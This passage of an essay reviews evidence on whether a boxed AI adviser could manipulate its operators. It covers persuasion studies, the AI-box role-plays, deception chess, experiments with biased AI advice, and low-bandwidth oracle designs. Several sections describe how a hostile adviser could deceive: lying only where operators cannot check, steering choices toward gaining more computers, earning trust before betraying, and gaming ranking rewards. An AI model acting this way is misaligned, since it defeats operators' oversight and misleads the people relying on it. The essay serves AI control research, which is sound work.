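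When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. Across the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In 2026, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

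Requiring an adviser to be honest would therefore do little to limit this kind of influence, as long as the adviser has enough true things to say. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-4o kept 64% of its effect when it was told to be accurate and still argued for a conspiracy theory.

This is good evidence that volume matters, but neither study varied only the number of claims. An instruction to use facts also changes the tone and structure of a reply, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways. The 2026 paper also leaves open why more claims would persuade more, and the answer matters for a boxed adviser.

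Each claim may make a message slightly more persuasive, in which case a cap on length reduces influence fairly steadily. Or readers may treat a long list of points as a sign of a strong case without weighing them, in which case a short answer loses that advantage altogether. More worryingly, most claims may do nothing, and a long answer may work because it is likely to include the one argument that a given reader finds convincing. An adviser that knew its operators well could then leave out the other 36 claims and persuade them almost as well.

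The 2025 results on personalisation give some reassurance about that last possibility. Telling a model about the participant's views, or training it on personal details such as age and party, added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. But those models had only a few facts about a stranger, so the results don't show how persuasive a model would be after a year of learning which arguments work on the same five people.

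### From 55 words to a few bits

A 55-word reply still carries about 275 bits of information, using the common estimate of roughly one bit per letter for ordinary English. Six such replies carry more than 1,600 bits, while a yes-or-no answer carries one. The experiment compared an adviser that wrote a great deal with one that still wrote a fair amount, and the second persuaded as well as coached champions.

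Extrapolating these results below 12 claims gives unreliable estimates. Going from 37 claims to 12, about 1.6 halvings, reduced the effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per halving. If that continued, the effect would fall from 9.7 points at 12 claims to about 7 at six, 4.5 at three, and almost nothing at one. But the 2025 conversations averaged only 5.6 claims and still moved people by 9.4 points, so either this estimated decline is too steep or the two studies' counts are not comparable. A bare "yes" also contains no supporting claim, yet it can decide what an operator does. Its influence comes mainly from the operator's trust in the adviser, which experiments on one-bit answers have to measure separately.

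In 2025 the researchers also had some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with the AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect of conversation. Neither study tested a single message at the shorter length.

Counting bits can also mislead, because a few bits of choice can matter a good deal when the options differ in their effect on the reader. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the predictor picked the most promising. A choice among 12 is only 3.6 bits, but it added 2.32 points to the effect of the open models in the test. It raised one small model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o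 of August 2024. The same procedure helped the leading commercial models less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar.

The 2026 experiment limited length and speed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. A minute and a half between replies gives readers time to think of objections, though it may also make them impatient. If the delay caused most of the effect, operators could get much of the protection by delaying long answers, but if the length did, they would have to accept short ones.

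The participants also differed from operators. They were members of the public discussing policy with a stranger for about £12 an hour, and they had no particular reason to suspect hostility. People trained to expect manipulation might be persuaded less. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* gives this some support. It found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in short, three-round conversations about economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. Experiments in which people receive deliberately bad advice test wariness more directly. Operators also have a weakness of their own, because they consult the adviser about things it knows better than they do, whereas most people already have some view on taxes or immigration.

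### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations also faded. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

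In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, compared with 14% of the AI's effect in the later follow-up. These figures are consistent with a steady fading, and they suggest that a single conversation is unlikely to produce a lasting conversion.

This is more reassuring for elections than for boxed advisers. A drug company that believes its adviser for only two weeks may sign a two-year contract in that time. The adviser's operators are also likely to ask it another question well before ten months have passed.

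### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Some people expect AI to become as superior to us at persuasion as it already is at chess. Sceptics reply that there is a low limit to how persuasive anyone can be. People hold on to their views, conversations are noisy, and famous persuaders may owe much of their success to circumstances. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues also noted that influential theories of communication propose hard psychological limits on how much people will change their views.

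The 2026 figures show that the experts in those experiments had not reached a ceiling on persuasion, at least in text conversation. The AI moved the same kind of reader several points further, but lost that lead when it had to write at human speed, so typing speed had apparently limited the humans. Someone looking only at the human results could have concluded that talent hardly matters and that readers could not be moved further, because individuals within each group of human persuaders differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points.

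A somewhat higher ceiling on AI persuasion remains plausible. In 2025, a tenfold increase in training computing power was associated with only 1.59 more points of persuasion, and size made no reliable difference among commercial models. Later training mattered more, with two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differing by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of the methods they had tried would move people by 15.9 points. The newer models of 2026 averaged 13.9. The comparison is loose because the issues and participants differed, but it shows no sign of a large increase.

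Reading speed may be part of the explanation. At 250 words a minute, six replies of 294 words take about seven minutes to read, half of a 14-minute conversation. Three times as many claims in the same style would take more than 20 minutes.

The ceiling on persuasion may be even lower for short messages. Bocconi University describes research on single 200-word messages in which increases in model size added less and less persuasiveness. The largest models' advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether a message was legible and on topic. This is encouraging for the low-bandwidth proposal, because limiting how much an adviser can say might cap its influence even as it became more capable. But the research is weak evidence about a system that could find arguments no person has thought of.

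The effects found so far are much too small to suggest that an AI could talk a wary operator into plugging in a network cable. But a 14-point shift could easily settle a choice between two compounds that the company's chemists rate about equally.

Other writers accept the laboratory results but doubt their importance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of the effect outside experiments, although every political campaign and intelligence agency could use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, attributes much of the difficulty to getting people to listen, which is harder than persuading them once they do. Linch places current AI between an average person and an average professional in persuasiveness, broadly defined to include building relationships and shaping mass opinion. These are good reasons to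 doubt that chatbots will soon decide elections, but they are less reassuring about a boxed adviser, because its operators built it in order to read its answers.

Linch also gives a reason to think that laboratory tests understate how persuasive AI can be. In OpenAI's test, paid raters compared GPT-4o's arguments with those of people on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran the same model on the forum, its accounts reached the 98th percentile. The accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. An AI adviser could not pose as a person to operators who know it is an AI, but it could lie about much else, and ethical rules keep most experiments from testing the effect of such lies.

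Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that people pay too much attention to psychological tricks, and that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that benefits you both and show them the evidence. On this view, a very capable AI could be superhuman at finding such actions and so gain a great deal of influence through honest argument alone. *Levels of superpersuasion* questions whether an AI could persuade people much by talk alone, because much human persuasion may depend on having something to offer, such as money or status.

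If several compounds would make the company money, a boxed adviser can recommend the one whose trials also require giving the adviser more computers. Limiting its answer to the compound's name removes its argument, but the adviser still chooses which compound to name. A company that has profited from the adviser's last five recommendations may not ask for an argument.

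## Whether people can use advice from an adviser that may be hostile

Operators who distrust their adviser might still benefit from it by acting on its good answers and ignoring its bad ones. If people could reliably tell the two apart, a hostile adviser, meaning one that gains when its operators choose badly, could do little more than waste their time, and there would be no strong reason to limit what it may say. Evidence from role-plays, chess games and controlled experiments shows that people are rather bad at telling good advice from bad, though some conditions help them.

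### The AI-box role-plays

In the earliest trials, people had the easier task of repeatedly refusing a single request. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought a sealed AI with one text channel would be safe because its makers could always decline to release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat. The other person, the gatekeeper, had to talk for at least two hours and would receive $10 for not releasing the AI.

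Yudkowsky played twice that year, the second time for $20, and both gatekeepers let him out. The second game took about four hours. Yudkowsky (2002) explained on a mailing list that the gatekeeper must listen for two hours, but the AI can continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to stay. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, he recounts playing three more games later, for stakes of up to $5,000, winning the first and losing the other two.

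Under the rules, which he wrote down after the second game, the gatekeeper could resist by any means short of walking away, including using bad logic and dropping out of character. The person playing the AI could not offer real money or make real threats. The AI won only if the gatekeeper knowingly chose to release it. Accepting the blueprint for a dangerous machine did not count as a loss, so we can learn almost nothing from the games about whether people can spot bad advice.

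The rules also removed most of the defences that real operators would have. If the gatekeeper asked for a week to think, the AI player could announce that the week had passed. The gatekeeper could not consult friends, and the AI player decided the result of any test of the AI's claims. A reader of one later write-up, *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating*, said they would respond to a real boxed AI by thinking overnight and asking some other smart people. On the other hand, a person played the AI, and a real AI might argue far better.

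Neither player may reveal what happened in the chat. Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from looking at a transcript and deciding that they wouldn't have been convinced. That worry is reasonable, because a different gatekeeper would have faced different arguments. But secrecy prevents anyone from checking how seriously the gatekeepers took their part. The computer scientist Hal Finney asked at the time how committed they had been, and what they imagined would happen if they gave in. He proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, and Yudkowsky agreed to suggest it the next time.

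Other people have had mixed results. After losing one game, the LessWrong user Tuxedage reported a win as the AI and another as the gatekeeper in the 2013 post *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage then lost two more games, and called victories for the AI the exception. The gatekeeper who had released Tuxedage no longer stood by the decision after some thought, and compared the experience to a phase that had lasted quite a while. In later games, the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* let the AI out, while the AI player in *Gatekeeper Victory* failed.

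Yudkowsky's record of three releases in five games is compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%. The players volunteered, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do show that some people who felt sure they could never be talked into releasing the AI were wrong, so an operator's confidence that they would refuse is a poor safeguard.

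### Chess with an adviser of unknown loyalty

Operators have a harder job than gatekeepers because they want something from the adviser and can't keep saying no. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying this problem in chess, where machines already play far better than people.

Before the game, a random draw assigns the player either an adviser that tries to help them win or one that tries to make them lose. Both advisers are much stronger at the game than the player, who knows the odds of the draw but not its result. A hostile adviser is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, so the player can benefit only by telling good suggestions from bad ones.

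The paper proposes this experiment but reports no games. An AI would play the role of the player at first, since training requires millions of games, and people could replace it later. To test whether the player listens, the researchers would have it choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to a suggested one. The main question is how low the chance of a friendly adviser has to be before a well-trained player ignores the advice. It would be worse news if the player did so whenever the chance was below 40% than if it did so only below 20%.

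Its simplest example involves no skill. One of *N* doors hides a prize. The adviser knows which door it is, while the player knows nothing and may open only one. A guess wins with probability 1/*N*. If the player follows the advice, they win when the adviser is friendly, which has probability *p*, and lose when it is hostile. Following the advice therefore pays when

*p* > 1/*N*

With forty doors, an adviser that is 90% likely to be hostile still raises the player's chance of winning from 2.5% to 10%.

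A drug company choosing among forty compounds might conclude that it should obey an adviser it hardly trusts. That would be rash. The company knows more than the player does, and if its chemists would find the best compound by themselves 30% of the time, blind obedience pays only when *p* is above 30%. The wrong doors may also be worse than empty. Suppose that one of them hides a loss *L* times as large as the prize, and that a hostile adviser always names that door. Following the advice is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and a guess is worth (1 − *L*)/*N*, so following pays only when

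*p* > (*L* + (1 − *L*)/*N*) / (1 + *L*)

If one of forty doors carries a loss ten times the size of the prize, the adviser has to be about 89% likely to be friendly for its advice to be worth following. Without that door, the threshold would be 2.5%.

Miller and colleagues note that a player in a nearly hopeless position would follow even an adviser that is probably hostile, because the player has little left to lose. They would exclude such positions from an experiment, since researchers could learn nothing about the player's judgement from obedience there. Similar situations matter a good deal outside experiments, because a company close to bankruptcy may gamble on advice that a healthy one would refuse.

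A friendly chess adviser may have to suggest a weaker move that the player can recognise as sound, because the best move can look bizarre to a human and a hostile adviser can offer any justification that a friendly one can. A hostile adviser has to find moves that look good but fail several turns later, and it may have to earn trust with real help before then. If it helps too much, the player may reach a position strong enough to win alone. A player who follows only the moves they understand is therefore harder to harm, but gets less out of a friendly adviser.

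### Two games of deception chess

People have tried a version of this with human advisers. In *Deception Chess* (2023), Zane describes a game in which a fairly weak player, Alex, faced a chess program somewhat stronger than himself. Three advisers, each stronger than the program, discussed every move with him in a group chat. Alex knew that some of them were lying. Two were, and the third, Zane, was honest.

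Alex won. He concentrated on judging the moves instead of working out whom to trust, took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good, and avoided positions that looked risky. He found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one, and believed he was playing better than he would have alone. But at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

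That liar had planned to give mostly good advice, build trust and betray Alex late in the game, but the program collapsed before he could do so. He did invent a worry that the queen might get trapped, to draw Alex away from what all three advisers thought was the best move. Analysis after the game showed that the worry was correct and had saved Alex from a possibly decisive blunder. Alex's suspicion also led him to turn down a sound move from Zane that looked like a sacrifice.

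By contrast, the player in the second game lost. He was new to chess, confused the notation and was short of time, and the advisers were much stronger than those in the first game. Near the end, one of the liars urged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the player took the rook anyway. Because the gap in skill was so large, the advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead, so they relied on general principles, which the liars could cite as easily as the honest adviser.

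Zane never organised a third game. Two games can't establish a pattern, especially when the players, the advisers and the opponent all changed between them. Still, the games illustrate how someone who can judge each suggestion can use advice from liars without knowing who is lying.

### What bad advice does to a choice with a right answer

Controlled experiments can directly measure how well people tell good advice from bad. Researchers let some people choose alone, give others good advice and give a third group bad advice. If people could tell the difference perfectly, those given bad advice would do as well as those who chose alone.

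*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) built such a test around a savings plan. The final sample was 3,700 people recruited online, some of whom played advisers or banks. Each investor first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into a fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index. Provider A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while B charged 6 units and 3%.

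The amount invested determines which provider is better, however the index moves. An investor who puts in 50 units keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 with A and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with B, before the growth that both funds share. An investor who puts in 100 units keeps 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. A is better up to 66 units and B from 67 upwards. Investors earned real money according to the result.

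Without an adviser, 63.7% of investors chose the better of the two providers. Others had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small and fast model. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote one provider but gave it no particular arguments or tactics. When it promoted the better provider, 87.2% of investors chose that provider. When it promoted the worse one, 34.4% still chose the better one, well below the 50% expected from random choice. Most of these investors sent only a few messages. Human advisers working for a commission shifted choices in the same directions, but by less.

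These figures give a practical version of the rule for doors. Someone who is about to consult an adviser, and will react as these investors did, gains on average only if the chance of a friendly adviser is above

(accuracy alone − accuracy with bad advice) / (accuracy with good advice − accuracy with bad advice)

For the investors as a whole, that is (63.7 − 34.4) / (87.2 − 34.4), or about 55%. The same calculation gives very different results for other groups. The last two rows of the table come from a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

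| People advised | Correct alone | With good advice | With bad advice | Break-even chance of a friendly adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All investors | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% | 55% |
| Investors putting in 66 units or less | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 21% |
| Investors putting in 67 units or more | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 84% |
| Quiz takers advised by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 55% |
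| Quiz takers advised by DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 68% |

Bad advice could hurt people who would have chosen well alone much more than good advice could help them. The investors who put in larger amounts knew more about finance, yet bad advice cut their accuracy from 88% to 48%. Greubel and colleagues conclude that financial literacy may not be enough to protect people from biased AI advice.

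That conclusion may be too strong. Provider B had the lower percentage fee and was the right choice for everyone who invested a large amount. An investor who followed the common rule of picking the lowest percentage would have been correct without understanding the problem, and could not have rebutted a chatbot that argued the other fee mattered more. The 88% probably includes both people who could do the calculation and people who followed a rule that happened to work. The experiment doesn't show how well the people who could do the calculation resisted the chatbot.

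Operators who can't work out the answer themselves are closer to the investors with a break-even point of 21%. But they may need far more trust than that, because the formula treats every error as equally bad. As the forty doors example showed, a single disastrous option can push the required trust close to certainty.

### Why a warning is not enough

Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more careful if they knew about a conflict of interest. Some investors therefore used a chatbot provided by a "bank", played by another participant whose bonus, they were told, depended on their choice. This disclosure made no measurable difference. With the bank's chatbot, 90.0% chose correctly after good advice and 35.2% after bad advice. The researchers cite a separate shopping experiment in which labels on sponsored products also had no significant effect.

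The warning was vague because investors did not know which choice would trigger the bonus. A notice that the bank earns more if you pick provider A might have worked better. Operators of a boxed adviser would also have only a vague warning, since they may know that the adviser could be hostile but won't know which answer it is steering them toward.

In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), Herweg argues that the objectives built into a system and the economic interests behind it are what matter, and that providers should have to monitor and audit its advice. This is sensible for a bank's chatbot, because an auditor can read its instructions, but it is less useful to the operators of a boxed adviser, since nobody can inspect that system's objectives.

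### Whether people notice

Vigilance would help if manipulation looked different from ordinary help. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested this with 233 people and three versions of GPT-4o. Each participant read about an imaginary person's problem (such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work), rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to the AI for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version tried to help. A second version had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics.

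In the financial problems, about 60% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option with either manipulative version. With the neutral version, the share was 36% according to the abstract and 28% according to the main text. In the emotional problems, the shares were about 42% with the manipulative versions and 13% with the neutral one. The list of tactics barely increased the number of harmful shifts.

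More than three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative version rated it as helpful. In the financial problems, 13% of those who talked to the version with only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% for the version with the tactics. The tactics seem to have made the AI easier to detect without making it more effective, so a capable adviser would presumably leave them out. But the choices were hypothetical, and people may think harder when their own money is at stake. In Greubel's experiment, where money was at stake, investors were only slightly less satisfied when the advice was bad. They rated their satisfaction with the neutrally presented chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when its advice was good and 3.75 when it was bad.

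In a much larger study, Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap between how manipulative an AI sounds and how much it achieves. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, then told it to use manipulative techniques on some participants and not to deceive others. A comparison group read cards that made a similarly one-sided case.

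In the policy experiments, a second model searched the conversations for eight warning signs, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found them in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's opinions on policy and getting them to act, for example by signing a petition. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of belief, and attacks on other groups with larger ones. Instructions to manipulate made a difference on a couple of measures in the experiments on other topics, so the techniques are not always useless.

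Operators might have a second system screen the adviser's answers and block any that appeal to fear or create false urgency. These results suggest that such a screen would remove the most obvious techniques but leave much of the influence in place.

Results from one setting may not hold in another, so an adviser that proves harmless on questions about health could still be very effective at manipulating people on questions about money. The AI's advantage over the cards was large for investments and small for supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. The cards on supplements were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of the difference. Participants in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States on nearly every comparison.

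### Learning to distrust an adviser

In most of these experiments people made a single decision, but Liu and colleagues gave 888 people ten quiz questions with two possible answers each, and paid them for accuracy. About two-fifths discussed each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers told to argue for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the others. Participants knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

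Participants could partly tell good advice from bad. They chose the answer that Claude argued for in 89% of cases when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. They also improved with practice. Over the quiz, their agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 14 percentage points, or about 1.6 points per question, while agreement with its right answers barely changed. After people had stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it, their overall agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same happened with DeepSeek v3 in a second study, but not with human persuaders.

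This is the most hopeful finding in the group, but it applies only when people can recognize that the adviser's answer is false. Participants became suspicious because they already knew an answer, for instance that venison isn't ox meat. Someone who believed the false answer would have had no reason to trust Claude less. The analysis was also exploratory, and people who know enough to spot a lie may be harder to mislead anyway.

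The researchers selected the questions on which Claude had to argue for falsehoods. A hostile adviser that could choose when to lie would be honest wherever its operators could check and lie only where they couldn't, so its record would look excellent. One of the liars in deception chess had much the same plan, and Alex ended up believing that this liar was probably the honest adviser.

### From crowd-workers to expert operators

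Feedback helps people if it reaches them before they have to rely on the adviser again. In chess, a player can often tell within a few moves that a suggestion was bad, and Alex noted who had recommended the moves that got him into trouble. The drug company may wait two years to learn that a compound has failed, and even then an honest adviser could have made the same mistake.

Being able to check an answer is more useful, since it works the first time. But people have to know what to check and then do it. Every investor in Greubel's experiment could have identified the better provider with two multiplications, but two-thirds of those with bad advice still chose the worse one. An organisation could do better by making the calculation compulsory, or by having somebody who hasn't seen the adviser's answer do it. Greubel and colleagues suggest something similar for banks, which would compare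 products automatically and refuse to recommend one that is worse in every case.

Knowing a subject helps when it lets someone judge the particular answer they are given. The beginner in the second chess game had honest expert advice throughout but could not tell that it was better than the liars' advice. Whether real expertise would have protected the investors is unclear, for the reasons above. None of these experiments gave hostile advice to professionals about their own field. Greubel and colleagues recruited professional financial advisers, but the advisers gave the advice instead of receiving it.

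Operators would have several advantages over the people in these studies. Greubel's participants typically finished in 14 minutes and earned about £4.50, and most had no reason to expect sabotage. A company deciding on a drug trial can take weeks, ask the adviser the same question in different forms, and consult colleagues who have never spoken to it. Those precautions could plausibly prevent many of the errors in the table, although nobody has measured how many.

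The advisers in these studies were also weak compared with the advanced systems at issue here. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are old models by December 2026, and GPT-5 mini was a small one when the investors used it. An informed person could have settled the questions in these studies within minutes. An operator who asks a system far more capable than any human chemist about an untested compound has more time than a crowd-worker, but may be no better able to see what is wrong with the answer. The most useful precaution may be to choose questions whose answers people can check, and to treat any other answers with caution.

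## Limiting the adviser to a short list of answers

Operators who can't judge an answer can still decide beforehand which answers the adviser may give. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed an extreme version that allows only "yes", "no" and "undetermined". They expected manipulation to take much longer under this limit. Arithmetic supports this, because an oracle would need more than 170 such answers to convey as much information as one 55-word reply, and the operators choose the questions.

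Three answers are too few for many purposes. A drug company with forty compounds could ask a single question with forty permitted replies instead of asking about each compound separately. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a list *L* of any length and add a reward meant to make the oracle pick the best item on it.

### One question from start to finish

For the drug company, the procedure would run as follows.

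1. The operators write *L*. It contains the names of the forty compounds and a blank, in case the oracle gives no answer.
2. They remove any answer that could be dangerous, such as a compound that someone could easily turn into a poison.
3. They ask one question. Software outside the oracle passes on the number of the chosen item and discards everything else.
4. They act on the answer by putting the compound into trials.
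5. They observe the result and pay the oracle a reward, under a rule that they fixed in advance.
6. The episode ends, and nothing that happens afterwards can change the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the last step crucial because an oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

### Deciding what goes on the list

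Operators may want to allow answers they haven't thought of. For this case, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating *K*, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permitting every message shorter than *K*.

It is hard to see how anyone could estimate *K*. "I can cure your son" is nineteen characters, and a limit that excluded it would allow little more than a couple of words. The sentence is harmless to an operator whose children are well, so *K* depends on who is reading and what the oracle knows about them. It also depends on the question, since a single "yes" is dangerous if the operators have asked whether to connect the oracle to the internet.

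Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. One entrant proposed asking the oracle how few bits it would need to do significant harm if it were malevolent. The entrant reasoned that if the oracle lied, people probably wouldn't want to read any of its other answers. But they would have no way of knowing that it had lied. A list of answers that people have written and read through, item by item, seems much safer than a limit on length.

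### Rewarding a good choice

The list defines only part of the question. Given the names of a thousand companies, an oracle could be choosing the one whose shares will rise most or the one most likely to go bankrupt. The reward settles which. To find the share that will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of answers on the list and *r*(*o*) is the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the company in hundredth place out of a thousand earns about 0.90.

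Stock prices are public, so ranking all thousand companies costs nothing, but the company with forty compounds would have to run forty trials to rank them. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a cheaper method for such cases, using research projects as an example. The operators fund the project the oracle recommends and a random one from the list, then base the oracle's reward on how much better the recommended project did.

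In a simpler version of Armstrong's contest, the oracle earns its reward if the judges think its project did better than the random one. If the random project is drawn from the rest of the list, this version gives the same average reward as the stock formula. A project ranked *r* beats |*L*| − *r* of the |*L*| − 1 others, so its chance of beating a random one is (|*L*| − *r*)/(|*L*| − 1). The company would need two trials instead of forty, if its judges can tell which of two compounds is better.

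The two versions can favour different answers. Suppose one compound is sure to be worth £100 million, more than nearly all the others, while another has a 30% chance of being worth £1 billion and is otherwise worthless. An oracle rewarded for winning the comparison will name the safe compound, while one rewarded by the margin will name the risky one, because it is worth £300 million on average. If operators choose the rule carelessly, the oracle may correctly name the best compound by a standard they didn't intend.

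The judges' verdict can be entirely subjective. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect that a capable enough oracle could work out what people want without being told, which would allow questions like "we'll know it when we see it". One of Armstrong's examples asks which of his friends will surprise him most in the next fortnight, partly so that he can learn what he means by "surprise". But subjective judges can be influenced, and may favour a project because they know the oracle chose it. An entry that asked the oracle to find the most underrated comment on a forum had a good remedy for this. The judges would score the oracle's choice along with several random comments, without knowing which was which.

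### When the answer changes the outcome

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the low-bandwidth oracle earns its reward after people have read the answer and acted on it, so it can gain from a prediction that makes itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers don't depend on anyone knowing them, or questions that are *top answer preserving*:

argmax 𝔼[*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅] = argmax 𝔼[*R*(*o*′)]

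The left-hand side is the item on the list that would score best if the oracle stayed silent (gave the blank answer, ∅). The right-hand side is the item that scores best when the oracle names it and people respond. If the two are the same, the oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would.

Suppose that the shares of three companies would rise by 3%, 2% and 1% if the oracle said nothing, and that investors push up the price of whichever share it names.

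| Company named | Rise without the oracle | Reward if naming it adds 0.5 points | Reward if naming it adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2% | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 1 |

If the push is small, the oracle earns the full reward only by answering A. A large push would earn it the full reward whatever it says, so any slight preference about the world could determine its answer. The condition holds here only if the push is smaller than A's lead of one percentage point. In Armstrong's stock example, the programmer invests discreetly, which would help to keep the push small.

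Keeping an honest answer private can also protect its value. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes two rivals who each search one of two places for a treasure and share it if they pick the same place. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If only one learns the location, that player's expected share rises to three-quarters, but if both learn it, each again expects half. The value of a single bit of true advice can therefore depend on who else reads it.

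### Questions from the 2019 contest

Armstrong told entrants to state how long each episode would last and how to calculate the outcome by the end of it. Some attractive questions are hard to fit to this rule. One entrant wanted the oracle to choose the most likely explanation for why we see no signs of alien life, but no result would arrive in time to score the oracle's answer.

According to Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), two LessWrong users shared the $350 prize for low-bandwidth questions. William_S proposed using the oracle to criticise a plan for building an AI that shares its makers' aims. People list possible lines of criticism, and the oracle picks one. The people then pick another at random, spend equal time on each, and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. A bad answer would mostly waste their time, although an oracle aiming to get a flawed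 plan carried out could forgo the reward and point them away from the flaw.

In Wei_Dai's entry, the oracle would say where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. Each possible answer combines a location on Earth with a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. The police would make a limited search there and go further only if they found enough evidence. Wei_Dai described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state". The reward would rise with the seriousness of the crime detected, so the judges would have to avoid counting a crime that the search provoked.

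Other entries asked for the most serious bug in a piece of software, the neighbourhoods to evacuate before the next natural disaster, or the best course of action from a list that people had drawn up. The number of possible answers varies enormously between these questions, given plausible figures for the size of the software, the number of neighbourhoods and the length of the list, even though the answers all look short.

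| Question | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 30 criticisms to consider | 30 | about 5 |
| Which of a million lines of code has a bug, and of which of 16 types | 16 million | about 24 |
| Which ten-metre square of the world's land to search, and which of 16 places to look | about 24 trillion | about 44 |
| Which of 100 neighbourhoods to evacuate, in any combination | about 10^30 | 100 |
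| Which ten of a million experiments are the most valuable | about 10^53 | about 178 |

The last row comes from an entry in which the oracle ranks a million experiments. A program picks three at random. People carry them out, and experts judge how much they learned from each before anyone sees the oracle's ranking. The oracle is rewarded only if it ranked the three in the same order as the experts did. The operators then read the ten experiments it ranked highest, in random order.

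The experts don't know the oracle's opinion, so it can't sway them. The scheme also tests the ranking well overall, but people will act on the ten favourites, and the chance that any of those is among the three tested experiments is only about one in 33,000. An oracle could rank everything else honestly, put ten harmful experiments at the top, and lose almost no reward.

### What counting answers can guarantee

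The number of possible answers matters because it limits how much harm a hostile choice can add to a random one. Suppose there are *N* answers on the list, and that answer *i* would lead to disaster with probability *q*ᵢ. If the operators drew an answer by lot, the chance of disaster would be the average:

*p* = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*_N) / *N*

The sum is therefore *Np*. None of the probabilities is negative, so the largest of them can't exceed the sum:

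probability of disaster with the worst answer ≤ *Np*

If a random answer would cause disaster once in a million times, the limits are as follows.

| Length of answer | Possible answers | Highest possible risk from the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.1% |
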